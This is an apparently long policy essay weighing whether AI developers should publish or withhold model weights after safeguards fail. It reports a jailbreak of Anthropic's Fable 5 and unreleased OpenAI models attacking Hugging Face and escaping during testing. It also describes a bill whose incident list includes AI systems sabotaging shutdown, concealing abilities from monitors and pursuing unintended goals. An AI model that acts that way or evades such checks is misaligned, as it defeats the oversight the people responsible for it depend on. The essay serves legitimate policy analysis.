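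In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive expects periods when the company will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further (Altman, 2026). He does not mention any promise to stop competing, though the charter, which contains one, was still on OpenAI's website in June. Not For Private Gain regards the promise as part of the 2025 agreements, but in September 2026 it asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed and to describe its preparations to keep the promise. A rival close to AGI therefore could not safely rely on OpenAI's help.

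### Why closing worked for Lavabit

A company might also close to deny a government something it wants. Lavabit, an American email provider with about 400,000 customers, did this in 2013. Investigators interested in a single customer had obtained a pen/trap order, which lets them record in real time who is communicating with whom. To carry it out, they demanded Lavabit's private encryption key. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Lavabit in court, objected that the key would let the government read every customer's messages.

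The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit* reports that on 1 August a judge told Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, to provide the key by the next day. Levison supplied it on paper, and the government asked for an electronic copy. On 5 August the judge approved a penalty of $5,000 a day. On 7 August Levison handed over a disk containing the keys and shut Lavabit down. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in April 2014. According to *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit*, the court did not decide whether the law obliges a company to surrender such keys, because Lavabit had not properly raised that point earlier.

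So Levison complied before he closed Lavabit, but closing it was still effective. The government wanted the key to watch messages as they passed through Lavabit's servers. Once the servers were off, there were no new messages to watch, though the key might have decrypted traffic that someone had already recorded. All of Lavabit's customers lost their email service because of an investigation into one of them.

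An AI developer could not protect its model in the same way, because a government that received the weights could run the model on its own chips after the company had gone. To get Levison's result, the developer would have to erase the weights before surrendering them. If a court had already ordered it to hand them over, it would be destroying what the court had demanded. Erasing them before any order arrived would be safer, but the developer would then be destroying its most valuable property on a suspicion. Closure would work better against a government that wanted the company's continuing help, for example in adapting the model to military tasks, because that help depends on the staff.

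### What a government could order

A government can also force a company to stop. Delaware, whose law governs OpenAI's for-profit company, allows its attorney general to ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter if the corporation abuses its powers. Courts are reluctant to do this to large working organisations. In 2022 a New York judge refused to let the state's attorney general seek the dissolution of the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, but allowed claims of financial misconduct to proceed. A court that did dissolve an AI company would have to decide what happened to the model weights, which creditors would want to sell.

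US regulators have made companies delete models without shutting the companies down. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, reached a settlement requiring Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures. The commission had accused Everalbum of deceiving users about how it used their personal data, so the case does not establish that the commission could order a developer to delete a model for being dangerous.

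Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down.

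The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident, in proportion to the danger. The bill defines such incidents as:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
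- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The bill does not allow the government to dissolve a company, and a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights. That makes the shutdown reversible and keeps evidence for investigators, but someone could still steal or seize the model.

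Representative Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in committee in late November, and he wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*, 2026). Senators were drafting a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

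Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill would also do little about stolen or published weights. When a company's leaders misuse a model, the model may be doing what its developer intends, and most of the bill's definitions would not apply.

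## The case for publishing powerful models as a general rule

Many supporters of open-weight AI think developers should publish capable models by default, without waiting for a safeguard to fail, and withhold one only for a special reason. They expect publication to lower risk from the start because more people can then study the models, use them for defence and avoid depending on the few companies that sell access.

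### The July 2026 letter and its signatories

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free-to-download model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which the chipmaker Nvidia posted online.

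Much of the letter is about economics. Startups and universities can build on an open model without training their own, customers can avoid being locked in to one supplier, and competition lowers prices. On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can fail too, that openness helps people build safeguards, and that defenders need broad access to capable models. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

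The first signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the following weekend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 names by 3 August, but not Anthropic, Apple, Thinking Machines or Safe Superintelligence. Absence did not always mean opposition, since Thinking Machines joined an alliance for open security tools that Nvidia launched on 27 July. Signing did not commit a company to publish anything, and OpenAI and Google still keep most of their models closed. The signatories ask governments to widen access to computing power, invest in shared training data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask them not to treat all distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs,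 as misappropriation.

Most of these companies stood to gain from the position they took. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. It also planned to spend $26 billion over five years on developing open-weight models, partly to make its hardware the industry standard, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because open models compete with its own. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared a government that could decide which models companies may offer.

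Anthropic had commercial reasons not to sign the letter. It sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones could reduce its margins (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The White House had also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. In a reply to the letter published on 27 July, Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but he opposed one and wrote that such protection "has never been my goal". Companies on both sides have so much money at stake that whether one signed is poor evidence about safety.

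### Whether closed models are safer

The signatories argue that outsiders may be unable to detect a closed model's failures, and that relying on a few such models means a failure in any one of them affects everyone. They had recent examples. The Stimson Center recounts that Amazon alerted White House officials to a jailbreak three days after Fable 5's public launch in June. In July, OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face.

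These cases show that keeping the weights private is not enough to make a model safe, but they don't show that publishing them is safer. A developer can still respond to a jailbreak of a hosted model, and the risk of theft favours publication only if exclusive access is more dangerous than public access. The Hugging Face attack also supports the argument less than it first appears to, because the models were still in testing when they escaped. A norm of publishing finished models would not have let outsiders examine them before then.

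The point about concentration is stronger. If thousands of businesses use the same hosted model, they all have to wait for its developer to fix a flaw, whereas anyone with the weights can try to fix their own copy. But a popular open model can spread a flaw widely. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, many of which could have inherited the same flaws.

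### Whether openness helps people build safeguards

Outside researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings, retrain it and look for hidden faults. The signatories compare this to open-source software, where many people inspect the code and find bugs that its makers missed. The Stimson Center makes the same comparison, but acknowledges that a single company might sometimes be better at finding bugs than a scattered community.

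Amodei disagreed that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and thought the opposite at least as likely. The signatories had been more tentative, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. His underlying objection is that it is very difficult for developers to apply guardrails to an open-weight model or monitor its use. Outside researchers may develop a better safeguard, but a criminal running a private copy of the model has no reason to install it.

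Supporters had partly answered this a few hours earlier, in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. The alliance's founders accept that people can strip the guardrails from open models, but argue that safety depends on much more than the weights. An AI agent (a model connected to tools that let it act) also needs limits on what it may access, a way to prove its identity and a log of its actions. Many organisations can inspect and improve these controls if the designs are open.

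Such controls can prevent accidents with an organisation's own agents, and an identity check might also keep out an attacker's agent. They do little to stop someone who asks a model for advice on a weapon and never connects it to anyone else's system. The supporters' answer therefore works better against accidents and some cyberattacks than against misuse in general.

### Whether broad access helps defenders

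Supporters' favourite example is Hugging Face's response to the July attack. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading hosted models, whose filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

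Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could approve known security teams in advance to prevent the refusals. It could also install a closed model on a customer's own hardware, an option the AI researcher Nathan Lambert mentions in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*. Either arrangement would have helped without publishing a model, but the victim would have needed to make it before the attack, whereas anyone can download an open model without asking. However, GLM-5.2 did the job without being the strongest model, so the case supports having capable open models more than it supports publishing the most powerful ones.

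Anthropic had itself complained about defenders losing access. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, the company argued that other models offered the same capability. About 100 cybersecurity leaders, including Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, signed a letter calling for the order's reversal. The Next Web sees the same argument in the July letter, that restrictions take a tool from people who follow the rules and leave it with those who don't. But it notes that Anthropic differed in wanting to keep selling a service it could control.

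The signatories wrote that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. That can be true even if attackers benefit more from wide access, and the letter does not compare the two effects. Amodei's objection concerns this comparison, and he used biology as his example. A capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defence would take years even if it went well, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

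Neither the letter nor the alliance's launch statement discusses biology. The fullest answer on the subject is in an earlier essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, by Howard (2023), a co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai. Howard expects that if an AI can find a weak point, such as a machine that prints DNA, defenders with the same AI will find it too. Securing all such machines would be a big job, but he thinks it would be much smaller and less invasive than controlling the world's computers. AI Frontiers similarly proposes that the companies that supply dangerous materials share the work of preventing misuse.

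This answers only part of the objection. Controls on specialised equipment would not stop an attack that used ordinary materials, and finding a weakness quickly does not mean anyone can fix it quickly. AI Frontiers also argued that the evidence of serious danger was too uncertain to justify restrictions. That argument was easier to defend in August 2025 than after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws.

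The Stimson Center accepts that danger and still favours openness. It cites Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, so restrictions provide only a short delay. It argues that governments should use that time to repair software, but the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The centre accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its argument applies once a dangerous ability is certain to spread, and gives a developer little reason to be the first to publish a model with that ability.

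### Liberty and concentrated power

Some supporters worry more about unequal access to powerful models than about safety from attackers. Howard wrote his essay against a 2023 proposal that governments set safety standards for the most powerful models and perhaps license their developers. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, even a pen, will do no harm. In his view, a government that insists on a guarantee will push developers to offer the public only a narrow, filtered service, while people inside the companies still have the full model.

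Howard expected anyone who wanted power to go after that full model. They could train their own, which he thought would cost around $100 million, or they could steal one, bribe someone for a copy or get a job that came with access. Eventually large companies, governments and organised criminals would have the full models, and everyone else would have the filtered service. He feared that such a large difference in power could end in violence. He proposed instead to punish harmful uses of AI while leaving people free to develop and share models.

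Howard compared publishing powerful models to the Enlightenment, when societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote. He wrote that most people are not bad and would use powerful AI to create and protect. The comparison is weakest where one person could do enormous damage, such as starting a pandemic with AI's help, because a single bad voter has almost no effect. Howard also thought that society had plenty of time to learn, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Progress over the next three years made that forecast look far too low.

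A more recent version of the liberty argument is about privacy. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident who uses AI to plan the next day's protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions and a government can demand them. She may not even be able to sign up, because paid services usually require a credit card from a trusted bank. She can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on her own computer.

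Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has trained dozens of activists to use AI assistants. He describes online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet is down. He admits that running AI locally is at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone cannot yet power the assistants that activists need. The largest models do not fit on a dissident's laptop, and if she rents a server to run one, she has to trust the server's owner. She gains most from good small models, which developers seldom consider too dangerous to publish, so his argument offers limited support for publishing the largest ones.

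AI Frontiers extends the worry to the economy, arguing that if every business must automate its work with AI that it can only rent, a few companies will control tools that everyone needs. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the choice as between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", although it is neutral about whether publication should continue.

### Dependence on one government

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made this worry international. The United States had restricted exports of chips before, but never of particular AI models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a column from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many governments, including American allies, began discussing how to secure access that nobody could withdraw. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI, launched GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic turned the two models off. It cited the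 ban as proof that American models were unreliable, and its shares rose 33%.

The policy writer Dean Ball had described the problem some months earlier, in the Interconnects conversation with Lambert. Foreign officials had told him they feared that a US president who was angry with a country such as Brazil might turn off the public services there that ran on American models. Ball saw a similar danger for Americans, because he expected people to depend on AI to speak and work, and the government to want control over it, sometimes for legitimate security reasons and sometimes to protect its own power. He called open weights "the insurance policy" in that conflict.

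Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute AI2, and Ball both doubted that anyone would keep funding powerful open models. Lambert said that the cost of competing at the frontier was moving towards a trillion dollars and that his own work was falling behind. He added that a very large model might cost $100,000 a day to run and would still need expert work to become a useful product. Ball was optimistic about open models in the long run but fairly pessimistic about the next five years.

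Downloading a model protects its owner from having it taken away, but doesn't guarantee access to a better one next year or to the chips that run it. Still, a country can usually keep its hospitals and tax offices working with a model that is good enough, even if it isn't the most powerful. As with Gladstein's dissident, the argument is strongest for models somewhat behind the frontier.

### What a general rule would leave for a conditional policy

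If developers routinely published powerful models, a promise to publish them after a safeguard failure would add little. No thief, government or company leader could gain exclusive access to a model that was already public.

Supporters of openness would also object to the delay before publication. While the developer holds the weights, outside researchers cannot examine them and defenders cannot build tools around them. According to Howard, thieves and ambitious insiders get their copies during this period, so they would already have a head start when the developer published.

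Emergency publication might not help defenders for some time. Lambert said that researchers at his institute had trouble with Qwen 3.5 because the surrounding software was partly broken, and that it takes a few weeks to get such a model working. Hugging Face drew a similar lesson from the attack and advised defenders to choose and test a model before they need it. The same applies to Ball's insurance policy, which people have to take out before the accident.

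Even if developers published powerful models as a general rule, there would still be some case for requiring publication when safeguards fail. Developers use their strongest models internally before release, and sometimes instead of release, as Anthropic was doing with Model 2. A thief or a disloyal executive could exploit a model during that period, however open the company was later. Requiring publication after a safeguard failure could cover this period, but it would force the developer to publish a model before it had finished testing it, or after the tests had gone badly.

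Few supporters would publish such a model anyway. AI Frontiers accepts restrictions when a model poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce, and would if necessary require outside evaluation before release. This resembles the zones that Tse and colleagues propose, except that they would require the developer to show that the risk of publication is acceptable, while AI Frontiers would require anyone who wants a restriction to show that the risk is unacceptable. A model that everyone agreed was too dangerous would stay closed under both approaches, and a failure of its safeguards would not by itself make it safer to publish.

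*Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests that a serious failure might end the publication of models instead of triggering a release. It predicts that open-weight models will cause some damage through hacking and that governments will then panic and ban them. It favours waiting for that over using up political influence on a ban now.

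## The case for withholding weights and using reversible measures

Opponents of publication argue that if a safeguard fails and a developer loses control over how people use a model, the developer should let fewer people use it until it regains control. A developer that still holds the weights can patch, restrict or withdraw the model, but it cannot do so to a downloaded copy. Even supporters of open weights accept, in the July letter (copy posted by Microsoft, 2026), that publication ends the developer's control.

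In the first days after a failure, a developer seldom knows how bad it is. A reported jailbreak may unlock one harmless task or a whole class of attacks, and a suspicious login may or may not mean that someone has copied the weights. If the alarm proves false, withdrawing the model will have deprived customers of a few weeks of service, while publishing it will have permanently given away a model the developer still controlled. A developer that expects to know more soon therefore has good reason to choose a step it can reverse. This reasoning does not hold when waiting could itself do permanent damage, for example if the people holding the model were using the delay to seize power.

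### If-then commitments

A developer that decides what to do only after a warning may talk itself into carrying on, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face. With an if-then commitment, the developer settles its response beforehand. If a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer delays release or further development until specified protections are in place.

The Carnegie Endowment primer on these commitments, whose author helped to develop the idea in 2023, works through one example:

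- **Ability:** the model can advise someone who is trying to make a chemical, biological or similar weapon, much as a human expert would.
- **Threshold:** with that advice, a malicious person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. The primer calls this the tripwire.
- **Required measures:** the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them.
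- **If the measures are not ready:** the developer neither deploys nor stores the model. In practice, it would have to pause development when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. Ideally, researchers would give one group of novices basic equipment and the model, give a second group only the equipment, and compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, because it would involve making real weapons. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, or have a human expert play the part of the model to learn where advice helps most. Most developers in 2024 used cheaper tests, such as written questions on chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be close to it.

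Tests can miss an ability that better prompts, extra tools or fine-tuning would bring out, and they can overstate one if the model repeats memorised answers. The primer therefore suggests a buffer, so that the required measures apply before a model clearly has the ability. To check the measures, a red team (people hired to attack a system to test it) tries to get the forbidden advice, and approves the safeguards only if it can't.

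A model past the tripwire could not meet these conditions once its weights were public, because anyone could undo its refusal training. This kind of if-then commitment therefore rules out publication at the level of danger where a failure rule would require it.

By 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published conditional release policies. OpenAI graded dangerous abilities from "low" to "critical". It would deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would stop developing one that remained "critical". Anthropic required stricter security for more capable models and promised to pause if it could not provide it. Google DeepMind chose its protections case by case. The policies were voluntary, and each company judged for itself whether it had complied.

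The primer describes if-then commitments as a compromise between people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect danger soon get protections that take effect soon, while sceptics agree to little more than regular testing. A promise to publish a model if its safeguards fail offers no such compromise, because people who fear the model's abilities would oppose publishing it.

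### Tiered release and the delay of GLM-5.3

Tiered release applies the same approach to openness. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models only when there is credible evidence of safety. They propose that outside evaluators help define the thresholds and that governments turn them into policy. In July 2025 they found no widely adopted standard for such decisions. One company could consider a model too dangerous to publish while another published a similar one after minimal testing. Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

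A forum post called *Proposal* suggests using a model's first users to judge when more people should have it. It builds on Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave its Mythos models to selected organisations for defensive security work. A standard group of organisations would get each new model two or three months early, use it to repair their own software, and report regularly on whether they thought it safe. They would only advise at first, but regulators might later require a large majority of the group to approve a release. The author expects reports of new bugs to become rare as the repairs progress, which would give the developer a visible sign that it could widen access.

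For an open-weight model, the last stage is final, so the earlier stages are the only opportunity to find problems.

Z.AI, for example, presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company said the model's hacking abilities had grown faster than expected (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.AI had specifically trained the model to find security flaws, so these abilities were not a complete surprise. The company announced a two-week delay to test and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, and open-source maintainers could have one of Z.AI's models scan their code for bugs.

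Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an unusual licence condition that requires any organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before it offers the model to others as a service. This condition may restrain a large cloud company but not a criminal, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

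A staged release protects people from a dangerous model only if bad results at one stage can cancel the next. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement. Z.AI gave defenders a two-week head start and then released the model to everyone. Two weeks is not long to repair software, given that Google waited 90 days before releasing its code for breaking SHA-1. Z.AI also announced the length of the delay before it had finished the tests, which suggests that it expected to publish.

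### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a complete example of a reversible response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

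At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relates the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.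 It argued that if the government recalled every model with a comparable weakness, companies would have to stop releasing new models.

Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

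The government restored access in steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the permission also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

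It is less clear that the filter satisfied the government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which changes had addressed the Commerce Department's concerns, particularly those about foreign nationals. The filter does not distinguish between users by nationality.

A rule that required publication after any jailbreak would have forced Anthropic to publish Fable 5's weights over a weakness that it fixed in less than three weeks. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model, so the public would have received the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners.

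An advocate of publication could reserve it for more severe jailbreaks. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a severity scale that might help set the threshold. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it requires and how easily others could find it. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, although Anthropic expects that people will eventually find them. But a developer that holds the weights can still withdraw the model if it can't patch a universal jailbreak. Greater severity therefore strengthens the case for restricting the model without adding any reason to publish it.

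### Amodei's programme

Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. In the July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei answered that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He described two dangers that he thought a ban would not address.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its models. The worst model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may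 carry more of this risk than closed ones. But the proposed ban would have stopped American businesses from using Chinese models, and those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

Amodei proposed instead that the United States stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, act against smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets a developer train a strong model with fewer chips. He expects the first two measures to keep Chinese developers behind, because China can produce few such chips itself. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

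Both measures are mainly about competition between states. They would also slow some of Anthropic's commercial rivals, though this doesn't make Amodei's reasoning wrong. They affect published weights only indirectly, by making it harder for developers outside the reach of American law to build dangerous models.

The third measure would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests for hacking, biological weapons and alignment before release. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. Amodei wants to use the tests to find out whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He accepts that testing has to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because a pandemic started with AI's help would threaten China as well.

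In August 2026, Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* reported that the US government's voluntary review of new frontier models would not cover open-weight models made by American companies. The argument from reversibility implies that this exclusion is backwards, because only a review before publication can prevent the release of dangerous weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, as developers of closed models should.

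### What export controls and bans can do

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to model weights for the first time, for models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that the rule excluded open-weight models. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that US export law treats technology as "published" when anyone may obtain it and pass it on, and the new rule did not apply to published weights. The Commerce Department said it exempted them because the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

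A year later, the Commerce Department had no general rule on weights to use against Anthropic. It instead sent the company an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It is doubtful that the law allows this for a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives its weights or source code, and that the department has long classified cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The regulations also do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled person could reverse-engineer its source code. This weakens the department's possible reply that users could distil the model from its answers.

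Weights fit the law much better, as Rozenshtein observes, because they are the technology itself. However, a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's computers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign staff but not foreign customers' access. The law therefore applies most clearly to transfers of weights, which the developer of a hosted model doesn't make to its customers. It also exempts weights once they are public.

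A government could change the exemption and require a licence before publication. This would stop a law-abiding American developer from publishing a dangerous model, even one it had promised to publish after a safeguard failure. But a licence rule cannot recall a file that people in many countries have already saved. Controls on chips can limit who trains the largest models or runs them at scale, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. An essay in Just Security predicted that controls on open-source models would be porous, and recommended choosing how to release each model according to its risk.

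A ban would have to go further than export controls. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to them. A listed company could still post its weights online. To keep Americans from using them, the government would also have to act against websites that share the weights and cloud companies that run the model, and it would still miss copies on private computers. People in other countries could keep using the model.

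A ban on American publication of weights would also raise a constitutional question. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should protect free speech in case they do. The commercial effect of a ban might also defeat its purpose. An August 2026 essay in Just Security warned that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models.

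A ban could therefore keep dangerous weights private only if it took effect before publication, in every country with a developer able to train such a model, which means at least the United States and China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing, and infers that it did not consider Kimi K3 or earlier models an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's view, because China already monitors its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems more likely to change it. Uren reported that Beijing was already considering export restrictions that could cover open-weight models. The two governments might agree on limits if they came to fear the same models, but they had not done so by the time Z.AI published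 GLM-5.3.

### Who controls the off switch

Whoever can withdraw a model from attackers can also withdraw it from critics, rivals or allies. The June order gave supporters of open weights a clear example. The Commerce Department issued it without warning, in a confidential letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the security concern. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. The government may have had a sound reason, but outsiders could not tell whether the order was a security measure or a punishment.

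Foreign governments had another reason for concern. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that a week before the order, the president issued a memorandum telling US security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system that American forces depended on. The United States then made Anthropic cut off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

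Staged access gives companies and their chosen partners a similar advantage. A commenter on *Proposal* argued that any test of trustworthiness will favour already powerful organisations, including governments, which have a stronger motive than most to develop biological weapons. The commenter also expected skilled attackers to work hard to pass or evade the test, while many ordinary defenders would not bother to apply. The post's author replied that a developer can watch a few dozen organisations much more easily than the whole public, and that a head start of two or three months is small. The commenter answered that a few months is a large part of the time between models, and that rotating the places would only pass them around a small set of similar organisations. The author has the better case if everyone later gets the same model, but the public received Fable 5, with many of Mythos 5's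 abilities blocked, and Anthropic set no date for removing the blocks.

Amodei answers the objection by proposing to put the power under law. Days before the June order, he called for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". During the suspension, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power if the process was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The United States had not built that process by the autumn. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the government's review in October as a de facto licensing system. Its rules were still unpublished, so it was unclear even which models it covered.

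The June suspension ended after 18 days partly because both sides wanted it to. Anthropic was losing business, and Rozenshtein thought the government feared that a long ban would damage confidence in the American AI industry. A government or chief executive who wanted exclusive use of a model would not feel this pressure to restore access. Withdrawal is reversible in practice only when someone other than the person who ordered it, such as a court, a legislature or an independent regulator, can get access restored. These institutions can correct misuse of the off switch without giving the model to attackers, but if the person in control can ignore them, withholding the weights protects the public from outsiders and not from that person.

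## When publication would lower the expected harm

Publishing a model's weights can only help protect the public against someone who already has them. Withholding the weights protects against people who don't, so the choice depends mainly on who is misusing the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, approaches this choice by asking how long withholding would keep a comparable model from each group of people.

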